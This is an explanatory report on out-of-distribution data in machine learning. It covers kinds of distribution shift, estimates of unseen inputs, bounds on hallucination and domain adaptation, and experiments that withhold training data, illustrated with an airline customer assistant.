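# Out-of-distribution data as a limit on AI models, and how it is collected from people

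## What out-of-distribution data is

Out-of-distribution (OOD) data are inputs unlike the examples that developers used to train a machine-learning model. Such a model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program, often billions of them, until its outputs fit the examples well. The training distribution is the range of inputs in those examples and how often each kind occurs. An input is OOD if it is absent from that distribution or very rare in it. Models tend to be less reliable on OOD inputs, and ordinary sampling seldom finds them, so developers ask people to write, film, record or demonstrate them.

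Suppose an airline trains a customer assistant on an archive of several million chat messages, each paired with a good agent's reply. Most of the messages concern lost bags, seat changes and refunds. Three customers then write to the assistant. The first, a musician, asks whether a cello needs its own seat in the cabin. The archive has only a handful of messages like this. The second asks whether the cabin-bag rule that the airline changed yesterday applies to a ticket bought in March. The archive predates the new rule, so no message mentions it. The third has missed the first flight of a six-leg trip on three carriers and wants the rest rebooked. The archive has many requests like this, and human agents find them hard too.

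### Rare, new and hard

Rarity and novelty depend on what is in the archive, where the cello appears a few times and yesterday's rule never does, while difficulty depends on how many steps the task takes and how much the solver must keep track of. The cello question is easy for anyone with the right page of the manual. The question about the new rule is even easier once somebody supplies the rule, but no amount of skill would let the assistant work it out from old messages. Missing information and difficulty therefore need different remedies. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a question about yesterday's event, which requires looking something up, with a twenty-digit multiplication, which requires a calculator.

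Testing whether rarity matters by itself requires pairs of tasks that are equally difficult but not equally common. The linguist R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues built such pairs in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) to test large language models, which learn by predicting the next word in large amounts of text. One pair used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. People online use a shift of thirteen to hide puzzle answers. A shift of two is no more complex but about 60 times rarer online, and OpenAI's GPT-4 decoded it much less accurately. GPT-4 also correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but gave a wrong answer when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

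That gap soon narrowed. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated part of the work on o1, an early OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, and found nearly equal accuracy on the common and rare variants. The difference came back when they made the tasks harder. For example, o1 sorted lists of words that all began with the letter i more reliably into alphabetical order than into reverse order. A strong model seems able to handle a task that is either rare or difficult, but is less reliable when the task is both.

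Programming languages that almost nobody uses give a more extreme example, but one that is harder to interpret. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) set the same 80 short problems in Python and in five obscure languages. The top models solved all of them in Python, but no model solved much more than 11% in the obscure languages. Part of the drop may come from difficulty rather than unfamiliarity, because these languages are awkward by design. Brainfuck, for example, has eight commands and a tape of memory cells.

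A follow-up helps separate rarity from difficulty. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, tested models on four of the languages and let them run code as often as they liked. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%. On Brainfuck, the two models mostly wrote Python programs that print out Brainfuck code. When the researchers forbade this, the number of problems GPT-5.4 solved fell from 79 to 29. Brainfuck was equally rare in both conditions, but using Python made the problems easier because Python handled the bookkeeping.

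### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs in training and those in testing or use. The term describes a whole stream of messages, while "OOD" usually describes a single message. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) divides distribution shifts into three types. Here, x is an input, y is its right answer, p(x) is how often each input occurs, and p(y|x) is the probability of each answer given the input.

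In a covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. At the airline, a new app might let customers dictate their messages, which would then arrive long and unpunctuated, though the right reply to each would be the same as before.

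In a label shift, also called prior probability shift, the frequency of the answers, p(y), changes, while the distribution of inputs for each answer, p(x|y), stays the same. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) mentions disease prevention, where fewer people catch the infection but those who do have the same symptoms. A storm at the airline's hub could cause a similar shift. Suppose the message "I need to do something about tonight" is equally typical of customers who want a refund and customers who want a later flight, and the storm doesn't change how either group writes. In an ordinary week, one in ten of these customers wants the refund and nine want the flight. During the storm, six want the refund and four want the flight, so the assistant's best guess for the same message changes from the flight to the refund.

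In concept shift, p(y|x) changes while p(x) stays the same, which is the reverse of covariate shift. For example, people may ask "How many bags can I take on board?" as often as they did last week and in the same words, but the old answer is wrong because the baggage rules changed yesterday. This kind of shift is hard to detect in practice because nothing in the message indicates that the correct answer has changed.

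Researchers do not use these names consistently. Hodge and colleagues use the arrival of a new category of answer as an example of label shift. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, call this "semantic shift", and their example is a program that tells dogs from cats and is then shown a fox.

### Why the term is slippery for large models

An engineer at the airline could search the archive and count the cellos, but outsiders cannot search the training data of the largest models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on what they disclose. The average was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, and training data was among the least disclosed topics.

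Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence. Sharma and Chopra counted public code repositories by language tag and found 684,596 for Python, 2,028 for Brainfuck and 11 for a language called Shakespeare. *OODBench* (2026), a set of test images, relies on an estimate of how much similar images overlap in content with the training data of open-source models, and assumes the result also holds for closed models. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by training a small model on simple stories without typos, so that a typo was almost certainly new to it. They also put typos into 5% of the words in exam questions, and the accuracy of a larger model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. The drop shows a real weakness, but web text is full of typos, so it is unclear whether those questions were out of distribution for Llama.

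A large model also has several training distributions. Developers usually train it first on a very large body of general text (pretraining), then on example instructions and replies, and finally on judgments about which replies are better. Wang and colleagues define an OOD input separately for each stage, as one that is unlikely under that stage's data. A coding request in an odd format can be ordinary in the pretraining data but unusual in the instruction data. The model then has the knowledge but fails to follow the instruction, and fixing that requires different new examples than filling a gap in knowledge would.

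New wording alone does not make a message out-of-distribution, since most twenty-word messages are ones that nobody has sent before. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) makes a related point about model-written text, which measures based on shared runs of words may count as new when it is only a paraphrase. A passenger who wants to bring a stuffed marlin aboard may be the first in the airline's history, but the request is essentially the same as the one about the cello, because both objects are long, fragile and too big for the locker. By contrast, the bag question after the rule change is worded exactly as before but requires a new answer.

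"Out of distribution" is such a flexible term that some may object that it explains nothing, since people can decide whether an input was inside or outside the distribution by looking at whether the model succeeded. "Outside" also has no definite size until someone names the larger range. It could mean one slightly odd baggage request or every task that people can do.

The technical literature gives this objection some support. By the definition that Tamang and colleagues use, test data are OOD whenever their distribution differs from the training distribution, which is nearly always the case outside a laboratory. For a self-driving car's sign detector, Hodge and colleagues distinguish a Chinese sign in a car built for Europe, a sign with only a few training images, and a sign that the model failed to learn because of how its developers set up the training. They count even the unlearned sign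 as OOD for the model, which is circular if OOD is then used to explain the failure. On the Brainfuck problems, GPT-5.4 solved at most about 6% when Sharma and Chopra allowed it five rounds of correction, but nearly all of them with free use of tools, so the language's unfamiliarity cannot alone explain the low score.

In this report, an input is out of distribution for a model when its kind is very rare in, or absent from, the data of the relevant training stage, whether or not the model answers it correctly. "Kind" refers to what the input asks for and what a right answer must draw on. Wording counts only when it is itself the obstacle. The cello and marlin examples are therefore out of distribution, as is any question that depends on yesterday's rule, including the old question about bags. The six-leg rebooking is in distribution, even if the assistant often gets it wrong. When the training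 data are secret, whether an input is out of distribution can only be estimated, and the estimate is only as good as the proxy used for the data.

### Two uses, training and testing

Requests about cellos, marlins, falcons or urns of ashes are each rare, but together such requests can make up a sizeable share of an airline assistant's work. Engineers call them the long tail. Coverage is the share of inputs in actual use that belong to a kind represented in the data. An airline that collects a thousand unusual requests can train the assistant on them to raise its coverage, or hold them back to test how it handles requests it has not seen.

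It cannot do both with the same request. Once the cello message has been used in training, a right answer to it may show only that the model has memorised the reply. A retired test question is still decent training material, but after that it can no longer be used as a test. Training on a request also makes similar requests less useful as tests. The position paper *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) proposes imagining a small ring around every training example and excluding any test item that falls inside one. Training on the cello message would probably rule out the marlin request as a test.

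Developers can spoil a test without training on it. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) examined a standard test for programs that answer questions about pictures, in which the usual answers deliberately differ between the training and test sets. Most published methods exploited this difference, for instance by answering mostly "yes" where the common training answer was "no". Researchers were also using the test set to choose between versions of a model, and each choice fits the model a little more closely to the test. Outsiders have trouble telling which tests are still clean. Wan and colleagues found no company that adequately disclosed how much its training data overlap with its tests.

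### The stages of collection from people

Waiting for customers to write in with rare requests is slow, and Hodge and colleagues add that some cases are too expensive, dangerous or infrequent to collect in the ordinary way. The airline therefore recruits contributors (paid crowdworkers, experts, volunteers or its own customers) to supply examples. The examples they can supply depend on their experience. A student who has never flown with an instrument will have to invent a cello request, while an orchestra's tour manager will remember twenty.

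Instructions come next. "Write a message to an airline" is a different task from "write a message that our assistant has probably never seen." Many instructions include a seed example as a starting point or an illustration. People then respond through a form, which may be a blank box, required fields or a phone camera.

The developer also decides whether contributors see a model's answers as they work. In standard collection, contributors write and submit requests without a model involved. With a model in the loop, the assistant answers each request while the contributor is still working. Collection becomes adversarial when the developer asks or pays contributors to find requests that the assistant gets wrong. Developers can pay by the hour, by the item or by the result, but a bonus for every wrong answer may encourage people to submit gibberish as well as realistic requests.

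The collection interface is everything the contributor sees and responds to, from the instructions to the payment rule, and it can leave patterns in the data. If half the contributors open with "Odd question, but", a model can learn to identify unusual requests by that phrase rather than by their content. Researchers call such a pattern an annotation artifact.

After submission, someone checks that the request makes sense and that the attached reply is right. This check can remove the data the developer wanted. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a handwriting dataset whose makers discard illegible characters, although some characters are more likely than others to be illegible. The last step is filtering, often with a difficulty filter, which keeps a contributed question only if chosen models fail it. At the airline, this filter would keep many six-leg rebookings, which are hard but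 familiar, and would drop the cello request if the assistant happened to get it right.

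## Theory of why unseen inputs limit reliability

### Error as a weighted sum

A model's overall error rate is the average of its error rates on different kinds of input, weighted by how often each kind comes up. If p(k) is the share of inputs that belong to kind k, and e(k) is the share of those inputs that the model gets wrong, then

total error = p(1) × e(1) + p(2) × e(2) + …

with one term for every kind. Suppose that 99% of the messages to the airline's assistant are familiar and it gets 1% of them wrong, while it gets 40% of the remaining, unfamiliar messages wrong. The familiar messages contribute 0.99 percentage points of error and the unfamiliar ones 0.40, which makes 1.39% in all. Less than a third of the mistakes involve anything unusual, and an engineer who looks only at the total has little reason to think about cellos.

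Now suppose the airline starts flying to a city with a big music festival, and unfamiliar messages rise to 5% of the total. The error rate becomes 0.95 + 2.00 = 2.95%, more than double what it was, although the assistant is as good at each kind of message as before. Unfamiliar messages now account for two thirds of the mistakes. If the engineers eliminated every mistake on familiar messages, the overall error rate would still be 2%. Halving the error rate on unfamiliar messages instead would bring it slightly lower, to 1.95%.

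The sum is true by definition and the 40% was assumed, so neither shows that models do worse on rare inputs. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys some reasons to expect a high figure, based on how training works. A fact's total influence on the model is proportional to how often it appears, and later adjustments from common material can overwrite the effect of a rare fact. A model can also fit its training text fairly well by guessing the typical case. It may learn that someone born in eighteenth-century France was probably a peasant, which is right for most such people but wrong for the particular person a user asks about. In the studies the paper reviews, accuracy falls non-linearly as facts become rarer, and rare facts need disproportionately more data.

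### Estimating how much is still unseen

The airline also needs to know what share of future requests will be of kinds its archive lacks. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the standard method to work by Alan Turing and Irving J. Good in the 1940s at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of kinds that occur exactly once in a sample, divided by the size of the sample. If the airline sorts 10,000 requests by kind and finds 1,200 kinds that occur only once, the chance that the next request is of an unseen kind is about 12%, so coverage is about 88%.

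This works because any request in the sample can be treated as if it had just arrived, with the other 9,999 as the requests already seen. It is new if it is the only one of its kind, which is true of 1,200 of the airline's 10,000 requests. After a sample of 9,999, the next request would therefore be of a new kind about 12% of the time, and adding one request to the sample hardly changes that figure. At the error rates assumed above, a 12% share of unfamiliar messages would bring the assistant's total error to 5.68%.

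Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) give a small example in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*. They asked a language model "Which oil producer is a close ally of the United States?" fifteen times and got six different answers, three of which appeared only once. The estimate is therefore 3/15, or 0.20, close to the 0.21 they had set as the true value for the exercise. But the estimate is fragile, because it would have dropped to 0.13 if one of the three one-off answers had appeared a second time in place of one "Saudi Arabia" answer.

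Estimates of the unseen share are much steadier with large samples. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error at roughly 0.6 divided by the sample size, so the typical error for 10,000 requests is at most about 0.8 percentage points. That is small if the true share is 12%, but large if it is 0.5%. According to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), no estimator's ratio to the true share approaches one for every possible distribution as the sample grows. Guaranteeing that relative accuracy therefore requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution's tail.

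The same counts can be used to predict how many new kinds of request further ordinary sampling would find. Suppose that 400 kinds occur exactly twice in the airline's sample. A formula by Good and Toulmin, which Vipulanandan and colleagues also use, then predicts about 0.1 × 1,200 − 0.01 × 400 = 116 new kinds in the next 1,000 requests. Staff would also have to read nearly 900 requests of kinds they already have. The formula works well up to a doubling of the sample but can become unstable beyond that, so the airline can forecast the next 10,000 requests but not the next million.

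The estimate assumes that requests are independent draws from an unchanging source. A storm that sends a thousand stranded passengers to the chat window at once violates both assumptions. The estimate also depends on how the airline defines a kind of request. If it files cellos and stuffed marlins separately, it will have more one-offs, and a higher estimate, than if it files both under long fragile objects.

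### One-off facts and false statements

A model can reliably answer questions like the one about yesterday's baggage rule only if its training data covers the answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, use birthdays as their example, since knowing a million people's birthdays does not help anyone work out the next person's. They proved a lower bound on how often a base model (a language model after pretraining and before any later training) makes false statements about such arbitrary facts. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear there exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

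Under the Good–Turing estimate, the share of facts that appear only once in the training text approximates the share of new questions about facts that never appear there. When 20% of the facts are one-offs, about 20% of new questions from the same source will concern people whose birthdays are missing from the training text. The model may still get the one-offs themselves right. But for the missing birthdays, a base model imitates its source, which usually gives a date, so the model gives one too, and only one of the 365 possible dates is right for each person.

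The full theorem holds with a probability of at least 99%:

false statements ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of one-offs among the N training examples, and E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. With a billion training examples, the second and third terms are about half a percentage point each, so if 20% of the examples are one-offs, the error rate is at least about 19%, less δ. With 10,000 examples, the third term alone is about 90 percentage points, so the bound gives no useful minimum. The airline could not apply the bound to its sample of requests because it is useful only for very large bodies of text.

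The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she predicts a 70% chance. For a language model, δ is calculated from the statements to which the model assigns more than a certain probability. It is the difference between their share of the model's output and their share of the training text. Kalai and colleagues show that ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because if δ were far from zero, scaling those probabilities up or down would fit the training text better.

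The theorem also assumes that the training text is free of errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that the questions come from the same source as the training examples. Relaxing these assumptions would tend to make the model err more, so they do little to weaken a lower bound on its errors. The assumption that matters most for the airline is that right answers are random and unrelated to one another. Yesterday's baggage rule is arbitrary in this sense, because the airline could have picked a different limit, but whether a cello fits under that limit depends on the limit and the cello's measurements.

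A model can also escape the bound by declining to answer. The theorem allows for "I don't know" in the training text, but a model that gives this answer much more often than its training text does is no longer calibrated, so the theorem no longer guarantees errors. Kalai and colleagues therefore call false statements inevitable only for base models. A database of questions and answers, joined to a calculator and programmed to say "I don't know" to everything else, would never make a false statement. Training after the base stage can move a language model partway toward this behavior, but common tests discourage it. The researchers examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, so a guess could only help. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer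 loses nine points, so guessing improves the expected score only if the model is more than 90% sure.

Abstaining prevents a false answer but does not supply the missing knowledge. A passenger who asks about the new baggage limit is better off hearing "I don't know" than the old limit, but still needs the new one. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web article on the same work, compares two models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, declined to answer 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 26% wrong. The newer model is far safer, but it got only 22% right, compared with 24% for o4-mini.

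Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could avoid false statements simply by being badly calibrated. Using an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, they found that avoiding false statements depends less on calibration than on whether the model gives any probability to statements outside its training data. If it does, with high probability some of those statements are false, and a larger training set alone does not fix this. Their proof relies on the restrictive assumption that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true.

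### The cost of finding rare failures at random

Before adding examples, the airline might test the assistant on a random sample of messages and see where it fails. If there are no failures, the textbook margin of error for a percentage is zero, which wrongly implies that the assistant never fails. Winkler, Smith and Fryback give the usual substitute, the rule of three, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. After n independent trials without a failure, the upper 95% confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. This bound is the failure rate p at which n successes in a row would have a 5% chance of happening. That chance is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p is close to 3/n.

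So 300 correct replies in a row are compatible with a failure rate of 1%, and ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 takes 30,000 correct replies. These bounds cover only the total in the error sum. After 3,000 correct replies, the airline can be fairly confident that the overall failure rate is below 0.1%, but if one message in a thousand is about an instrument, the assistant could still get nearly all of those wrong. To show that it fails on fewer than 1% of instrument messages, the airline needs about 300 of them, and it would have to sample about 300,000 messages at random to get that many.

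When a model fails on a small fraction of a rare kind of input, random sampling seldom finds the failures, because their share of all inputs is the product of the two fractions. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost describe a classifier that looks for hate speech on web pages so that advertisers can avoid it. Suppose that 0.1% of pages are hateful (they say the true figure is lower) and that the classifier is right about 95% of both hateful and harmless pages. In a random sample of 20,000 pages, it would on average catch 19 of the 20 hateful pages, miss one, and raise about 1,000 false alarms on harmless pages. A person who spends half a minute on each page would work for about 167 hours, on average, to find a single miss. By the rule of three, they would have to check 60,000 pages for a 95% chance of finding at least one. A company that filters a billion pages with this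 classifier would let through about 50,000 hateful ones.

Errors on unseen inputs don't always come to light by themselves. A cardholder complains about a fraudulent charge, but if a classifier labels a hateful page as harmless, quite possibly nobody will tell the company. A common shortcut is to have people check the inputs the model is least certain about. This finds more errors per hour, but by design it misses unknown unknowns, the inputs on which a model is confident and wrong. Attenberg and colleagues proposed paying people to search for these instead.

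### What a model can learn about a shifted distribution

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that no learning method is guaranteed to work out from old examples how to treat new inputs without assumptions about how the two are related. A cleverer method therefore can't be guaranteed to make the frequency of unseen inputs unimportant without such assumptions. In the paper's set-up, the learner receives old inputs with the right answers and new inputs without them. The airline would be in this position if it had its archive of messages and replies, plus a log of messages from the new dictation app that no agent had yet answered.

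Theorists have considered three assumptions about how the old and new data are related. The first, covariate shift, is that the right answer for each input stays the same. The second is that the old and new inputs have similar distributions. The third is that some single rule, among those the learner is choosing from, does well on both old and new data. Researchers most often invoke covariate shift, but combining it with either of the other assumptions does not guarantee success. The other two together are enough without it, even for the simplest method, picking the rule with the fewest errors on the old data.

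The covariate-shift assumption can hold and still be useless to a learner. Suppose the old inputs are odd numbers, for which the right answer is always "no", and the new inputs are even numbers, for which it is always "yes". The assumption holds because no number has two different right answers. The old and new inputs are also distributed alike, since any stretch of the number line contains nearly equal shares of each. If the learner has to choose among rules that assign "yes" to numbers below some cut-off and "no" to numbers above it, it will learn from the old data to answer "no" everywhere, and it will be wrong about almost every new input.

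The proof generalises this by comparing two possible worlds with the same old data and the same new inputs. The right answer to every new input is "yes" in one world and "no" in the other. The learner has the same information in both, so it produces the same rule, and that rule's error rates on the new inputs add up to 100%. The rule is therefore wrong at least half the time in at least one world. More examples like the old data do not help, because they would also be the same in both worlds.

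Engineers often re-weight the old data so that the archived messages most like the new ones count for more, but this isn't reliable either. Ben-David and colleagues construct one task where re-weighting cuts the error from 100% to nearly zero, and another, with the same data available to the learner, where it raises the error from zero to nearly 100%.

The combination that works has a bound attached, which *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) sets out:

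error on new inputs ≤ error on old inputs + d/2 + λ + an allowance for sample size

Here d/2 reflects how differently the old and new inputs are spread over the regions where candidate rules disagree, and λ is the best single rule's error on the old inputs plus its error on the new ones. If the assistant gets 1% of archived messages wrong, d/2 is 10% and λ is 3%, then it gets at most 14% of the new messages wrong, plus the allowance. The airline can estimate d from messages alone, but to estimate λ it needs the right answers to new messages. A concept shift affects λ. For the cabin-bag question after the rule change, d is zero, but λ is large because any fixed reply is wrong either for the archive or for today.

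The impossibility theorems apply only to learners with no answered examples from the new distribution, which is the strongest theoretical reason to ask people for such examples. The airline can use a log of strange messages to see how the questions have changed, but someone still has to write the replies. The survey gives a rough idea of how many answered examples are needed. Once the number of new ones exceeds V/A², where V measures how flexible the set of candidate rules is and A measures how far apart the old and new distributions are, the old data become a hindrance. If V is 100 and A is 0.5, the threshold is 400 examples. If A is 0.1, it rises to 10,000, because old data that closely resemble the new remain useful for longer. For a network with billions of adjustable numbers, the formula gives thresholds far too large to plan by, so it is useful mainly for showing that the threshold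 rises with V and falls as A increases.

In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner describe settings where new inputs, even without answers, provably reduce the number of answered examples a learner needs. They also show that the total amount of data required can grow without limit as the range of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions.

### Why an unseen input need not be a failure

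These theorems describe the worst case. The impossibility proof relies on a world where the answers to new inputs are the opposite of what the old ones suggest. Such a world is logically possible, but airline rules seldom work that way. A model that has read about cabin dimensions, fragile cargo and the rules for buying a second seat can combine them to answer questions about flying with a cello, a marlin or a grandfather clock, even if it has seen no examples involving those items. There are far more of these combinations than there are parts to combine.

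The theory of false statements allows for this by separating arbitrary facts from systematic ones, whose truth follows from rules. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) give the example that 2.345754 is less than 8.754, which hardly anyone has ever written down but anyone who understands decimals gets right. They also point out that if every unseen statement were equally likely to be true, as Kalai and Vempala had assumed, a model could practically never discover anything. Yet in 2026 AI models contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about polynomial functions. The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true is plainly false for mathematics, and presumably for many of the questions that customers ask an airline.

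Uzunoglu and colleagues instead suppose that the training data make some unseen statements more plausible than others. These plausible candidates form a frontier between what the data already settle and the mass of arbitrary falsehoods, and each has a probability between α and β of being true. A model that makes statements from this frontier produces true and false ones in a ratio between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If the candidates are between 20% and 50% likely to be true, the model makes between one and four false statements for every new true one. In the earlier theory, the share of facts that appear only once in training set a minimum for falsehoods. Here it also limits how much a model can discover, and a larger share raises that limit. Uzunoglu and colleagues' own training experiments agree with this prediction. On this account, a model's errors and its new true statements both come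 from unseen territory, in a proportion that depends on how much structure the subject has.

Models can also fail on inputs that are common in their training data. Kalai and colleagues consider an old type of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. After both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", its prediction depends only on "out of", so it cannot reliably choose between "her mind" and "his mind". Because the defect is in the model, it will be wrong at least half the time on average, however often both sentences appear in its training text.

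The sum requires both the frequency of unseen kinds and the error rate on them. Good–Turing gives a fair estimate of the frequency, provided that the source is stable and the airline has settled what counts as a kind. The mathematics doesn't give the error rate, which could be close to 100% for a rule announced yesterday that the assistant can't look up, and close to the ordinary 1% for a marlin. Researchers have to measure it by controlling what a model is trained on and testing it on what they left out.

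## Experiments that vary what a model was trained on

Researchers can find out what a gap in the training data does to a model by creating the gap themselves. They leave out one kind of input, train a model on the rest and test it on what they left out. Often they also add back a few of the missing examples and see how fast the errors disappear. The airline could do this by deleting every message about a musical instrument from its archive, training a second assistant on the rest and comparing the two assistants on cello questions. Any difference beyond chance would be due to the deleted messages.

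Tests of public models cannot isolate the cause in this way. When GPT-4 failed on the rare cipher, McCoy and colleagues could count how often such ciphers appear online, but they could not know which web pages OpenAI had used or how often it had repeated them. They also could not retrain GPT-4 with more ciphers and everything else unchanged. Most researchers who want to control the training data cannot afford to train a large language model from scratch, so they use small models and artificial tasks, or take an existing model and control only the last stage of its training. If they use an existing model, its pretraining data may still have included whatever they leave out.

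### Stories without typing errors

The typo experiment by Suresh and colleagues is very well controlled. They trained a model with 25 million parameters (its adjustable numbers) on 650 million tokens of simple, typo-free stories written by GPT-4. Tokens are the units in which a model reads text, and in this experiment each token was a single character. Larger models usually read in chunks of several letters, so a typo can change how they divide up a whole word, but here it changed only one character. The researchers then put one typo into each of a chosen share of the words.

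The experiment measured the model's internal activity rather than its wrong answers. It used a sparse autoencoder, a simpler network that describes this activity as a short list of active features, out of 4,096 possible ones. When every word contained a typo, the description needed nearly 30% more features than it did for clean text. The number rose almost linearly with the share of misspelled words, so there was no obvious point at which the text stopped being familiar. Extra features are not errors, however, and they do not necessarily mean that the model understood the text less well.

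To measure accuracy, the researchers used exam questions and larger models, including the Llama model whose score fell by almost 16 points. With typos in 5% of the words, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini fell from 82.1% to 74.9% and GPT-5-thinking-nano fell from 91.3% to 86.5%, although in most cases GPT-5-thinking-nano's written reasoning suggested that it had detected the typo. The drops were similar but somewhat smaller on a version of the exam designed to exclude questions the models might have memorised. The study gives no accuracy figures for models whose training data is known.

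Experiments with the small model also suggest which missing examples are worth adding. Suresh and colleagues scored misspelled stories by how unusual the active features were and how badly the autoencoder reconstructed the model's activity. They sorted the stories into ten equal groups by score and fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on one group at a time. Stories in the top 30% led to a final prediction error more than 3% lower than stories in the bottom tenth, and matched the bottom tenth's result in two thirds as many training steps. The advantage was small and depended on which layers the researchers used to score the stories. With scores from the middle layers, moderately unusual stories worked best.

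### Letter puzzles with a missing combination

Many language models write out their working before they answer, a practice called chain-of-thought reasoning. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, asked whether this helps with problems unlike those in training. They trained models of between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters from scratch on puzzles about strings of letters. One operation, a shift, moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other, a rotation, moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each puzzle gives a string and two operations to apply in order, and the model must write the intermediate string and then the answer.

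The two operations, shifting and rotating, can be paired in four ways, and the researchers could leave any pair out of training. Models trained on the three pairs that include a shift solved every puzzle of those kinds but only 0.01% of the puzzles with two rotations. The researchers traced such successes to strings like ANAN, for which shifting and rotating give the same result.

The mistakes repeated steps from training. One model, trained only on a shift followed by a rotation, received the string HUSP and instructions to shift it twice. It correctly wrote UHFC after the first shift, but then rotated this to get HFCU, as it had always done in training. The right answer is HUSP, because two shifts of 13 bring every letter back to where it started. Models with the same training, when asked to rotate first and shift second, gave the right answer every time but with the wrong working. Their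 answers were still right because the order of these two operations doesn't affect the result. When the researchers replaced the shift with an operation for which order does matter, the models solved none of the reversed puzzles.

Models trained on four-letter strings also failed every puzzle with three or five letters, and one of them gave a four-letter answer to a five-letter puzzle.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning copies patterns from training and is a "brittle mirage" outside them, but their results support a narrower claim. A model trained on only three pairs of operations has had little opportunity to learn that the operations are separate and can go in any order. The rule "finish the way the training puzzles finished" fits its training data equally well. A model trained on thirty operations and most of their 900 pairs might well solve the remaining pairs,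 and an experiment with two or three operations cannot rule this out.

The paper also gives a mathematical bound on the error rate. Like the bound for domain adaptation, it adds a penalty for the distance between the old and new distributions. For a pair of operations that never occurs in training, the penalty is 200 percentage points, so the bound allows any error rate.

As a check on larger models, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B, with about 8 and 14 billion parameters, on the same puzzles. Llama solved 8.5% of the puzzles with a left-out pair, and Qwen solved 0.01%. Before fine-tuning, both had answered at random, presumably because the notation does not show what the operations do. The researchers then trained them on about three million examples of a very narrow kind, which is a good way to teach a fixed routine. Describing the two operations in words would make for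 a fairer test of what large models can do.

The models quickly learned to solve the missing kind of puzzle when it made up about 15 in every 100,000 training examples. Zhao and colleagues call this a patch, since each addition only slightly widens the range of problems the models can handle. In a related test with unfamiliar arrangements of letters, new examples helped only with strings that closely resembled them. A few examples can fix a gap, but the person collecting the data has to know where the gap is.

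### Mathematics problems that need new methods

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve some mathematics problems. They used a program to generate problems from 40 templates, which let them choose the method each problem required. They trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts many solutions and training makes the ones that lead to right answers more likely. Each experiment used 1,000 training problems. The test problems were harder versions of the training problems, combinations of two skills the model had practised separately, or problems that looked familiar but required a new method.

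| What the test required | Change on problems like those in training | Change on the left-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| The same method on harder problems | Logic puzzles: up 61 points | Up 53 points |
| The same method on harder problems | Geometry: up 31 points | Up 8 points |
| Two separately practised skills together | Rotating polygons: up nearly 70 points | Mostly little or no gain |
| A new method | Rank of a matrix: up 56 points | Down 30 points |

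Training on easy problems improved accuracy on somewhat harder ones, within limits. On greatest common divisor problems, training on the two easiest levels raised accuracy on the third from 6% to 10%, but training on the four easiest levels left accuracy on the fifth unchanged at 3%.

Combining skills was even harder. A model trained to find the roots of polynomials and the greatest common divisor of whole numbers did no better than before on problems that needed both skills. Training on some other pairs of skills did improve scores on combined problems, by 7.5 and 15 points in the best cases, but the gains shrank when the researchers replaced one skill with a similar one.

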